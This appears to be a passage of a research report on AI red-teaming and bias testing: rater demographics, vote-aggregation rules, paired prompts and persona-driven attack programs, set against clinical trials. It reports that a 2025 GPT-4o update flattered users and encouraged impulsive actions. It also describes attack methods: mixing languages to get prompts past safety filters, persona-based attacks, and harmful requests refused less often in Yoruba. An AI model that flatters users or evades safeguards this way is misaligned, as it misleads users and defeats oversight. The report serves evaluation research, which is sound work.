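Many people mix languages within a sentence, and Rastogi and colleagues tested whether this gets prompts past safety filters. They took the students' mixed-language prompts, translated the non-English parts into English and ran both versions through two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma let through 39% of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged. The equivalent figure for Perspective API was about 25%.

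But the filters also flagged some mixed prompts whose English versions they had passed. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the English versions and 4.9% of the mixed ones, and Perspective API flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages greatly changed which prompts the filters flagged but barely changed how many, so a company that compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that language made no difference.

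### Expertise and practice

The Singapore challenge also allows a rough comparison between experts and a larger, looser group of 308 people from seven countries who took part online in December 2024. Annotators accepted 61% of the failures the online group submitted (1,887 of 3,104) and 60% of those the experts submitted (1,335 of 2,209). The online participants were apparently about as good as the experts at recognising what the annotators would count as bias.

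The experts each found between 25 and 30 accepted failures in half a day, compared with about six for each online participant over 12 days. But the gap could be due to effort as much as expertise, because the experts attended a scheduled session in person, while the online participants could log in whenever they liked and many may have tried only a few prompts.

There is less evidence about professional knowledge. *STAR* used medical professionals to judge conversations about medicine, but did not compare attacks written by them with attacks written by other people. It therefore cannot show whether clinicians would write prompts that expose more dangerous medical advice.

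Practice can confound any of these comparisons. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a South Korean study, people struggled at first to expose bias against their own group but improved markedly after their first success. A panel that has worked for 12 weeks should therefore do better than one that has worked for an afternoon, whatever its members' backgrounds.

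### Instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which the instructions given to red-teamers differ, including length, the harms they name and whether they give examples. The instructions range from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced human prompt writers with a program and changed only its instructions. They started from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers. They rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The program wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, 22,500 attacks in all. Another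 program judged the answers.

Changing the kind of harm typically multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and changing the model multiplied them by about 1.31. These factors would raise the overall success rate from about 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model, although both effects were modest. The comparison of in-group and out-group writers in *STAR* was too imprecise to rule out an effect of background of similar size.

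More detailed instructions did not generally help. Success rates for physical harm and harm to autonomy fell as the instructions became more specific. On the best-guarded of the five models, the rate for physical harm fell from about 14% to 5%, because naming a severe harm tended to make the model refuse. A company that replaces a broad panel with precise instructions may therefore miss some failures that a vaguer request would have exposed.

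Instructions with examples had a success rate of 22%, compared with 14% for those without. This is weaker evidence, because only some of the five original instructions led to versions with examples, and the originals also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues also say their simulations are no substitute for research with people. Unlike this program, a person with relevant experience might ignore a narrow instruction or think of something it doesn't mention.

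Instructions also influence which topics a panel covers. *STAR* sorted its conversations into 20 topics, together with similar numbers of conversations from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the 2023 DEF CON event and a set that real users had flagged for bad behaviour by a Google model. The two topics dominated by racism and gender bias made up 42% of the *STAR* conversations, 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEF CON's. The panels and models also differed, but the most obvious explanation is that the *STAR* instructions asked for attacks on race and gender.

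The chatbot was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict. The researchers found this because their instructions assigned targets that combined race and gender, and both in-group and out-group writers carried out the attacks.

None of the three exercises matched what the users had flagged. About 30% of the flagged conversations were requests for advice or recommendations, which made up no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming dataset. Another 13% involved software or image analysis, which the red-teamers almost never tried. Part of the gap arose because users flag unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones, and because the *STAR* interface did not let people upload files. But the *STAR* panel was much more varied than Anthropic's and still came hardly any closer to these everyday failures,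 probably because nobody had asked its members to look for them.

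## Whether the rater's background changes what is counted as a failure

In *STAR*, raters from the group under attack counted more failures than other raters, but the two sets of raters mostly judged different conversations. A better test is to have many people from each group rate the same outputs. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) did this with images, producing a dataset called DIVE. Women gave somewhat higher harm scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters, but scores hardly differed between generations.

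### A thousand images and thirty groups

The DIVE raters were 637 people in the United States and Britain. They formed 30 groups of about 20, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They judged 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The images contained sexual content, violence or bias, such as a stereotyped picture of "a group of typical scientists". Each person saw about 50 images and scored each one twice from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful it was to them and once for how harmful other people would find it.

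The panel was broad in only some respects. Everyone spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The researchers filled the five ethnic groups using a recruitment website's categories, counting Middle Eastern people as East Asian and Southeast Asian people as South Asian.

| Comparison | Average score for harm to self | Probability that the first group scores higher, harm to self | The same, harm to others |
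|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z (18–27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The figure of 0.55 is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a woman is higher than one from a man, with a tie counted as half. The comparison is between people of the same generation and ethnicity who were judging images on the same topic. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, and 0.55 does not mean that women found 55% of the images harmful. If the two scores tied 40% of the time, for example, the woman's would be higher 35% of the time and the man's 25% of the time (0.35 + half of 0.40 = 0.55).

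These differences are small. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, 0.55 would correspond to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations and 0.57 to about 0.25. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.2 small. The difference between generations was statistically significant only because there were nearly 32,000 ratings, enough to detect a difference too small to matter.

All three gaps were narrower when people judged the harm to others. A company can therefore change how much its panel's make-up matters by rewording the question.

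Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Men agreed with other men about as much as they agreed with women, so replacing one man with another would change a panel's verdicts almost as much as replacing him with a woman.

Younger Black raters were the clearest exception. Agreement within each group was 0.33 for Black raters in Generation Z and 0.31 for Black millennials, but each group's agreement with everyone else was only 0.24. Black raters aged 44 and over did not show this pattern clearly. A company that filled its places for Black raters with older people might therefore miss the most distinctive pattern of ratings in the data.

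The researchers had also chosen images likely to divide people. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, the online challenge whose participants submitted images they considered harmful. Five people trained in safety rules had then judged each one. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which the six opinions, including the submitter's, were most evenly split. All six had agreed that the image was unsafe for 44% of the submissions in the original challenge, but for only 5.5% of the images in DIVE. The differences between groups would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample of a model's outputs, many of which nobody would object to.

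### Experts and other raters

An earlier paper on the same images and raters, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), compared the broad panel with the trained raters (the "experts"). For 25% of the images, the broad panel found the image unsafe but most experts considered it safe. The disagreement was greatest over images showing bias. The experts also objected to some violent images that the broad panel accepted. The researchers did not know the experts' age, sex or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether the difference came from training or background.

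The same comparison had given the opposite result for chatbots. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Google's in-house safety experts judged every conversation, as did each of the 104 people in the United States who remained after 19 careless raters were removed. The experts and the majority of the 104 disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone rated 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the majority alone rated 4% unsafe.

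Majority voting may account for some of this apparent leniency. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation counted as unsafe to the crowd only if that rating won the majority vote, so many conversations could pass even though dozens of people had rated them unsafe.

Rastogi and colleagues did not explain this reversal in their 2024 paper, though they noted that people may interpret images in more varied ways than text. The choice of material could explain much of it. None of the five experts had voted "unsafe" for 366 of the 1,000 images (Rastogi and colleagues write at one point that all five had, but their own table shows the reverse), and only one had for another 228. The experts' majority verdict was "safe" for about three quarters of the images, so the broad panel had far more chances to find harm the experts had missed than to clear images the experts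 had judged unsafe. In DICES, earlier raters had labelled half of the conversations safe and half unsafe. Neither study therefore establishes that experts are generally stricter or more lenient than other people.

A third comparison comes from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to draw biased answers from medical AI systems. The researchers tested Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that is now well out of date. On a separate mixture of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings. Health equity specialists, who study unfair differences in health between groups, reported it in 22.0% of theirs. Members of the public, called "consumers" in the paper, reported bias more often than either group.

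The difference between physicians and equity specialists in how often they reported bias depended on the questions. On the mixed questions, the specialists reported bias nearly three times as often as the physicians. Across the EquityMedQA sets, physicians reported it in 14.1% of answers and specialists in 12.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among the consumers, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black people reported more than White people, but men and women did not differ significantly. In DIVE, ratings differed by gender but hardly by generation. Of these differences, only the one between Black and White raters appeared in both studies, so a company cannot assume that a trait that affects ratings of one kind of output will affect ratings of another.

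Pfohl and colleagues point out that consumers may have reported more bias because they brought a wider range of perspectives, or because they lacked medical knowledge and flagged answers out of caution. Their higher rate of reported bias is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### How poorly demographics predict a rater's judgment

Other researchers doubt that a rater's demographic group is very informative. A difference between two groups' averages reveals little about any one member, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Even if women are stricter raters on average, a particular woman may well be more lenient than most men.

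Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a program to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would judge whether online comments were toxic. The basic version learned from each person's own ratings, and a second version also learned from the ratings of everyone in the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. Adding these groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and random groups of the same sizes worked just as well. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the predictions for women scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

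The test made it hard for demographics to improve the predictions, because the program already had a sample of each person's ratings. A company recruiting new raters usually has no such sample. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation by training a language model on five rating tasks, including the DICES conversations, and testing it on raters who were not in the training data. Adding these raters' age, gender, race and education barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

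For people whose ratings were in the training data, demographic information did improve the model's predictions a little, though much less than an ID number for each person. Most of the improvement from demographics was for people with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them. The model had apparently learned how those individuals rate, but little about how demographic groups rate.

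Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured the effect more directly in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Some raters are stricter than others whatever they are judging. Across eight datasets, age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained an average of only 5.25% of this variation. The share in DIVE was 8.9%. Grouping raters by the cultural values of their countries explained about as much, 5.08%. Roughly 95% of the variation in strictness was therefore between people whom a demographic quota would treat as the same.

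The content being rated usually affects the label much more than the rater's demographics do. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined how people label sexism in tweets and found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Demographics and unexplained error together made up the other 8%. Yet the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of tweets, although the paper treats their 74% agreement as a sign of consistency. Some of that disagreement would be due to chance if few people of each sex rated each tweet.

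### Small averages, large differences on some outputs

A small average gap between two groups of raters can't rule out large differences on particular outputs. Suppose the groups judge 100 outputs. They are equally likely to object to 90 of them, but 80% of group B and only 20% of group A object to each of the other ten. The average gap is six percentage points, about the size of the gap between *STAR*'s two sets of raters. If group A were stricter by the same margin on ten of those 90, the average gap would be zero.

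There is some evidence that raters' backgrounds affect what they count as a failure. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined how raters' traits interact with the wording of hateful or offensive text. In the two datasets analysed in full, no trait had a clear effect by itself, but some did in combination with particular wording. In one, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. The patterns varied a lot between datasets, so they are not yet a reliable guide for choosing raters. *PluriHarms* (2026), which covers only English prompts and US raters, also found that judgments of harm depend jointly on the prompt and the rater.

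Rastogi and colleagues looked for such outputs in DIVE by simulating small panels. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images that the group's panels usually flagged and the other panels usually passed. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other panels passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. Women's panels flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men's panels passed.

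Some of these may be due to chance in who rated which image. An average image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so repeatedly drawing five of them gave nearly the same panel every time. If those six raters were unusually strict, their strictness would appear in the simulation as their group's view. Running the simulation with randomly formed groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would show how many such images would appear by chance.

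Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often safety ratings would miss a problem that only one cultural group sees. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or more secular, and whether people there valued survival or self-expression more. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets, and 13.9% did in DIVE. One was an angry comment asking how long the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

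Chance probably accounts for a good deal of the 10% figure. The method can be applied with as few as three raters from each group. Suppose two groups have the same view of a borderline item, and each rater has a 50% chance of objecting. With three raters per group, the method would classify about 22% of such items as culturally sensitive. (This happens when the numbers objecting in the two groups are three and one, three and none, or two and none, which has a combined probability of 14 in 64.) When the researchers required stronger evidence, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

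Chance does not explain everything, however. In a larger set of 990 DICES conversations, with raters in India and the United States, only the Indian raters judged 107 conversations unsafe, and only the American raters judged another 23 unsafe. Chance alone would have produced a more even split. Part of the imbalance may be due to the Indian raters being stricter in general, but an American panel would still have missed those 107 conversations.

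### Language models as judges

Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could supply the missing views. They asked a small version of Google's Gemma to score the DIVE images, first with no description of the rater and then with a persona prompt, such as an instruction to judge as an Asian woman of Generation X. They compared the model's scores with people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The persona prompts raised the correlation from 0.024 to 0.23. Adding examples of human ratings made no further difference.

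The improvement may not come from the persona. The prompt with a persona defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the prompt without one, as printed in the paper, requested a score from 0 to 4 with no indication of which end was harmful. A model that had to guess could easily produce scores unrelated to people's. A fairer test would define the scale in both prompts and check whether each persona's scores match its own group's better than other groups'. Even with personas, the correlation was low and similar across groups, between 0.22 and 0.25.

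Saakyan and colleagues tested four models. Two were trained on human ratings, and two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were given only instructions. On the dataset that covered all four cultural groups, none was consistently better than a rule that always answered "unsafe". The trained models were more useful for picking out items on which the groups were likely to disagree, which a company could then send to human raters. All four models were small and well behind the best now available.

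### When the majority outvotes the person who notices

A rater who recognises a failure has little effect if the other raters outvote them. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness. Five physicians and five health-equity specialists rated the answer, and one person in each group objected. A majority vote in either group would have passed it.

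Pfohl and colleagues found that groups of raters differed more when one objection was enough to flag an answer, and less when a majority had to object. The rule for combining ratings can matter more than who is on the panel.

Suppose 80% of group B would flag an output and 20% of group A would. Five raters from A would produce a majority of at least three flags only 6% of the time. Replacing one of them with a rater from B raises this to 15%. If the B rater flags the output, at least two of the four A raters must also flag it, which has an 18% chance. If the B rater does not, at least three of the four must flag it, which has a 3% chance. The total is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 15%.

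| Raters from B on a panel of five | Chance that a majority flags the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 65% |

If the one B rater's flag is enough on its own to record a failure, the chance of recording it is 80%. That is more than five times the chance in the second row of the table, with the same five people. If one flag from any rater were enough, even a panel drawn entirely from A would flag the output 67% of the time.

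The price is more false alarms. Suppose a company tests 1,000 outputs. Twenty are failures that divide the groups as above, and the other 980 are harmless, but each rater has a 10% chance of flagging any of them by mistake. With four raters from A and one from B, the expected results are:

| Rule | Failures found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must flag the output | 3 | 8 |
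| The B rater alone decides | 16 | 98 |
| Any one flag is enough | 18 | 401 |
| The B rater flags it and a second B rater agrees | 13 | 10 |

When the B rater alone decides, 98 of the 114 flagged outputs are harmless. If the company trained its model to avoid all 114, the model could start refusing reasonable requests. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers always side with the group that objects instead of adjusting the model for the places where people use it.

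Asking a second B rater to check the first one's flags removes most of the false alarms. This method produces about as many false alarms as the majority vote, finds four times as many failures, and requires only 114 extra ratings. But it assumes that the two B raters err independently. If the same ambiguous wording misled both every time, all 98 false alarms would remain.

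## Varying the prompt instead of recruiting the person

To learn how a drug affects women over 70, an investigator has to recruit some who will take it, but someone testing a chatbot can add "I'm a 74-year-old woman" to a prompt and run it again. The comparison between AI evaluation and clinical trials is weakest here, because testers may be able to easily describe a group they would struggle to recruit.

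### The price of a patient and the price of an answer

Moore, Heyward and colleagues, in *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, used an industry costing tool to estimate what companies spent on 225 pivotal trials of drugs approved in the United States from 2015 to 2017. The median estimate was $41,413 per patient, and the middle half ranged from about $30,000 to $75,000. These estimates exclude the cost of the drug itself and of the company's own work designing the trial.

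Real accounts of trial costs are rare, but *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* (Gotham, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses those of a trial that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan. The trial cost €61,460 for each of its 552 patients, partly because the charity had to equip some of the sites. Other trials cost much less. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* puts one set of publicly funded British trials at probably around £3,000 per participant. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each extra month of one patient's participation adds about $6,475 to a company's research spending, but that figure includes laboratory work and overheads.

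Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paid $14.68 for 37,440 answers from AI models, or about 4 cents per hundred. Stronger models cost more. Anthropic's product page for one of the best public models, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A 200-token question with a 500-token answer therefore costs about 2.2 cents, and the median price of one trial patient would buy about 1.9 million such answers. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens each time, including its reasoning, the same money would buy about 200,000.

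### What the low price buys

By varying the prompt, a tester can sample any group at any size. Giving a drug to 600 members of a group, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 200, would cost about $25 million at the median price per participant. Sending 600 short questions to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $13.

The tester also chooses what share of the prompts represents each group. A group that would make up 5% of a trial can make up half of the prompts at no extra cost. Detecting a difference between that group and everyone else then takes about one fifth of the sample that a 5% share would require.

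A tester can ask a model the same question twice, changing only one word. A clinical trial can't test a drug on the same patient once as a man and once as a woman, so it has to compare different people, who also differ in weight, diet and much else. Developers keep changing their models after release, and they can repeat the whole test after every update.

In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so a company needs to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter. Young and Matthews, who tested how models assess pain on a scale from 0 to 10, chose one point as their threshold, half the change that clinicians usually consider important.

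### A paired prompt test with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a company writes 1,000 different questions about renting a home and runs each one twice, with a different name at the end. Raters then mark each answer as a failure or a pass:

| | Version B fails | Version B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A fails** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Version A passes** | 60 | 820 | 880 |
| **Total** | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

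The 920 pairs in which both versions fail or both pass give no sign of which name does worse. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. If b pairs fail only in version B and c pairs fail only in version A, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20

If the name made no difference, each of the 80 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 50,000 tests. The failure rate is 12% with one name and 16% with the other, and the true gap is probably between 2.3 and 5.7 percentage points.

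If the company had instead asked the model one set of 1,000 questions under the first name and an unrelated set under the second, the same failure rates would have given a statistic of only about 6.6. Some questions are harder than others, which adds noise to an unpaired comparison. The company would have needed about 3,000 questions per name to match the paired result.

Some of the 80 changed answers would probably have changed even if the company had run version A again, with the same name, because a model's answers vary. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which switching the patient's gender changed between 10% and 44% of answers, depending on the model. In another study they cite, clinical models changed between 2.5% and 24% of their decisions when the prompt stayed the same. A tester needs both figures for the same model and task to know how much of the change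 is due to gender.

The questions also have to differ in more than wording. If the company had made its 1,000 pairs by rewording six questions, it would have only six independent results. Each of the six differences can point either way, which gives 2^6, or 64, patterns, and all six point the same way in only two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03, however many times the model answers.

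### What paired tests have found

Early results were mixed. Young and Matthews recount that Hofmann and colleagues found language models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI studied how its chatbot responded to users with different names and found limited bias in average conversations.

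In November 2026 Young and Matthews tested whether models had picked up the well-documented bias of doctors in the United States, who give minority patients less treatment for pain than White patients. They gave descriptions of patients in pain to 24 configurations of 17 models, and varied only race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the patient's name. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms.

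None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than asking the identical question again. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White men, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

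The results for opioids were less precise, and in 16 of 238 comparisons the researchers could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in how often a model recommended the high dose. They also left out the strongest models available and had every model answer a single question in a fixed format. So this is good evidence against a large bias in this task, but it doesn't cover a long conversation with a worried patient.

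Two of their smaller findings show how easily such a test can go wrong. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers, which left little room for bias to appear. Later, one model seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men. It almost disappeared when the researchers compared the other patients with Todd Walsh instead of Greg Baker. If they had used only one name per group, they could have mistaken an effect of the name for an effect of race.

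Other recent tests have found clear bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that decisions by GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model systematically favoured some groups when the models were given information about race and gender. Adding this information moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into about 98% or 2%. This average counts movement in either direction, so the gap between groups may be much smaller.

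The results may differ because bias depends heavily on the question. Staab and colleagues built a program that searches for questions likely to expose it. One model writes a question with a blank for, say, the user's sex. The target model answers three times for each way of filling the blank, to reduce the role of chance. A judge model then scores the bias across all the answers. It lowers the score if the difference is relevant to the question, if the target openly discusses the bias, or if the difference comes from the target refusing one version. The program keeps the questions with the highest scores, rewrites some of the rest and writes more on topics that have already produced bias.

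The researchers removed unsuitable questions, leaving 407 on sex, race and religion. In one, a company's co-founder asks for an email proposing a fair split of the shares. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male founder but an equal third for a female one. More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of nine models. Building the collection cost about $150 per attribute, and testing another model on it costs about $8 per attribute.

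The program kept only questions that had provoked bias, so its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter it. They are compatible with OpenAI's finding of limited bias in average conversations. A test on typical questions would be closer to a clinical trial than this search, which is more like red-teaming.

Bias scores fell by about 40% when Staab and colleagues replaced explicit labels with names. Researchers have often suspected the opposite, that labels hide bias, because a model trained to be careful about race may be less careful when a name only hints at it. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the program had selected these questions for their high scores with labels, and almost any rewording would probably have lowered the scores somewhat.

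The choice of demographic cue, such as a name or a dialect, can also change the conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same group, and dialect differed most from the others in its effect. Answers were more alike for two different groups signalled in the same way than for one group signalled in two ways. A company that tests a model only with names could therefore declare it fair to a group even if it responds badly to that group's dialect.

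Language can matter without any mention of the user, as when GPT-4o mini refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in English.

### Giving the attacking program a persona

Paired tests vary the person the model appears to be serving, but a red-teaming program can also vary the attacker. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this by having a language model write attacks in the character of someone else.

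Their method starts with a harmful request from a public collection. An existing program, RainbowPlus, picks a kind of harm and a style of attack, and has a language model rewrite the request to fit. The researchers add a persona to these instructions, which they either write in advance or generate for the request. To generate one, a model invents a character, scores it and the current one from 0 to 1 on how well they suit the request, and keeps the one with the higher score. A model then rewrites the request as that character might phrase it. The target model answers, and a judge model labels the answer safe or unsafe.

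The personas were of two kinds. Descriptions of "experts", such as a political strategist, concentrated on their profession and behaviour. Descriptions of ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor, gave details like age, ethnicity, religion and wealth. GPT-4o played the writer, the target and the judge, and produced 2,000 prompts in each condition:

| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity of wording |
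|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Generated experts alone | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users alone | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RainbowPlus with generated experts | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| RainbowPlus with generated ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Expert personas alone had a success rate about 45% higher than RainbowPlus's. Ordinary-user personas alone did worse than RainbowPlus, although their prompts scored higher on diversity. That score rises when prompts share fewer words, so it measures variety in wording, not in failure modes.

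In a follow-up on six models, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found that adding generated expert personas to RainbowPlus raised the average success rate from 0.153 to 0.223. Adding generated ordinary-user personas raised it only to 0.160, and two ordinary-user personas that the researchers wrote by hand did slightly worse than no persona. The researchers tentatively suggest that demographic and everyday details make prompts more varied, while a stated motive makes them more successful.

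If so, the gain in attack success came mostly from a kind of expertise. The best single persona in the 2025 study, a "historical revisionist" with a success rate of 0.28, did well partly because it placed requests in a historical setting, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. These results are poor evidence that a demographically broader set of personas finds more failures. Neither study compared the personas with real people who fit the same descriptions.

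In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues write that personas are far from capturing people's real expertise and lived experience, and can be "fairly stereotypical". They say the method is not designed to imitate how people with those backgrounds would attack a model. They also warn that a judge model may be unreliable on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups.

The 2026 paper also reports observations of 11 professionals using the tool. One said most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than like its own members. But all 11 were surprised by the prompts generated from personas they had written themselves, and said they would not have thought of those directions. People who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas had fewer. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small,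 but it suggests that personas are more useful as a starting point for human testers than as a replacement for them.

### Attributes nobody has named

A program can only vary the attributes someone has specified, so a test that varies race and sex could miss a bias about caste, however many prompts it uses.

Testing every combination of known attributes would still miss failures that depend on an attribute left off the list. Ten attributes with four values each give 4^10, or about 1.05 million, combinations. At 2.2 cents an answer, asking one question for each combination would cost about $23,000, less than the median cost per patient in a clinical trial.

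Some methods depend less on a list. A persona generator invents its own characters, and in one condition of the 2025 study it produced 200. The search program that Staab and colleagues built must be given the attribute to vary, but it finds the topics itself, such as parental care when the attribute is sex. A company could also begin with the failures by running a large and varied set of real users' questions, collecting the bad answers and looking for what the questions had in common. The test of drug-safety screening against European regulators' discussions gave some support to looking for failures first, since most of the subgroup risks it detected would also have appeared in routine screening of all patients.

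Even so, a judge has to recognise the bad answers before anyone can sort them, and a generator creates fictional people from what it has already learned about people like them. A broad panel and a cheap program complement each other best here, because once one person mentions caste, the program can run thousands of tests on it.

### Prompts that people would not write

A prompt translated into Yoruba is still an English speaker's question. A Yoruba speaker might mix two languages, spell informally or ask about something else. Persona prompts have a similar weakness. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that an explicit description such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger stereotypes more readily than a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". Deng and colleagues recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, and asking someone from the community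 to review the persona when the stakes are high.

More realistic prompts make a paired test harder to interpret. If only the name changes, the name must explain any systematic difference in the responses. But a change of dialect may also change the vocabulary, the tone and the user's apparent education, so the tester can't tell which of these caused the difference. A company could get round this by collecting 300 prompts from real speakers to estimate how often the model fails them, and then using edited pairs to find out why.

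Collecting the prompts requires some recruitment, but much less than a trial does. Once a few dozen speakers have supplied them, the company can reuse them on every new model, although it will need new prompts as people's language and uses of the models change.

### Who judges, and who is harmed

For most of these tests, judging the answers costs more than generating them. If a rater earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes to compare a pair of answers, 1,000 pairs take about 33 hours and cost $667. Generating 2,000 short answers with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $43.

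A program can do much of this work when the question is whether two answers differ. Young and Matthews needed no judge, because the models gave a number for pain and chose a treatment from a list. Staab and colleagues used a judge model, and its scores correlated well with those of 47 people. On the questions about sex, a second judge model from another company gave similar scores. A model is less reliable when asked to rate as a member of a particular group. In DIVE, the collection of 1,000 images, the scores models gave this way corresponded only weakly to people's.

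But some failures harm one group even when the model answers both versions of the prompt the same way. If a model repeats Med-PaLM 2's error about skin thickness to every user, a paired test that changes the user's race will find nothing, because both answers contain the same mistake. Someone with the relevant knowledge would have to notice the error.

Simulated users also cannot be hurt, so tests with them measure a chatbot's behaviour but not the harm it causes. A program can play a lonely teenager in 10,000 conversations, and a judge can count how often the chatbot discourages the teenager from seeing friends, but nobody becomes dependent on the chatbot. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested an influence campaign on simulated people.

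Drug investigators accept this kind of indirect measure when they check a drug's effect on the heart's electrical cycle, because earlier research linked changes in that cycle to dangerous rhythms. If studies of real teenagers established that certain replies lead to dependence, a company could count those replies in simulated conversations at almost no cost. Until then, the company will still have to recruit teenagers, though simulations can help it decide which conversations to study.

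## AI failures found only after release

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Many users could ignore this, but it was probably more dangerous for someone who was losing touch with reality. Failures like this are the closest AI equivalent of a drug reaction that harms one group of patients and is discovered only in general use.

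### An update that users liked

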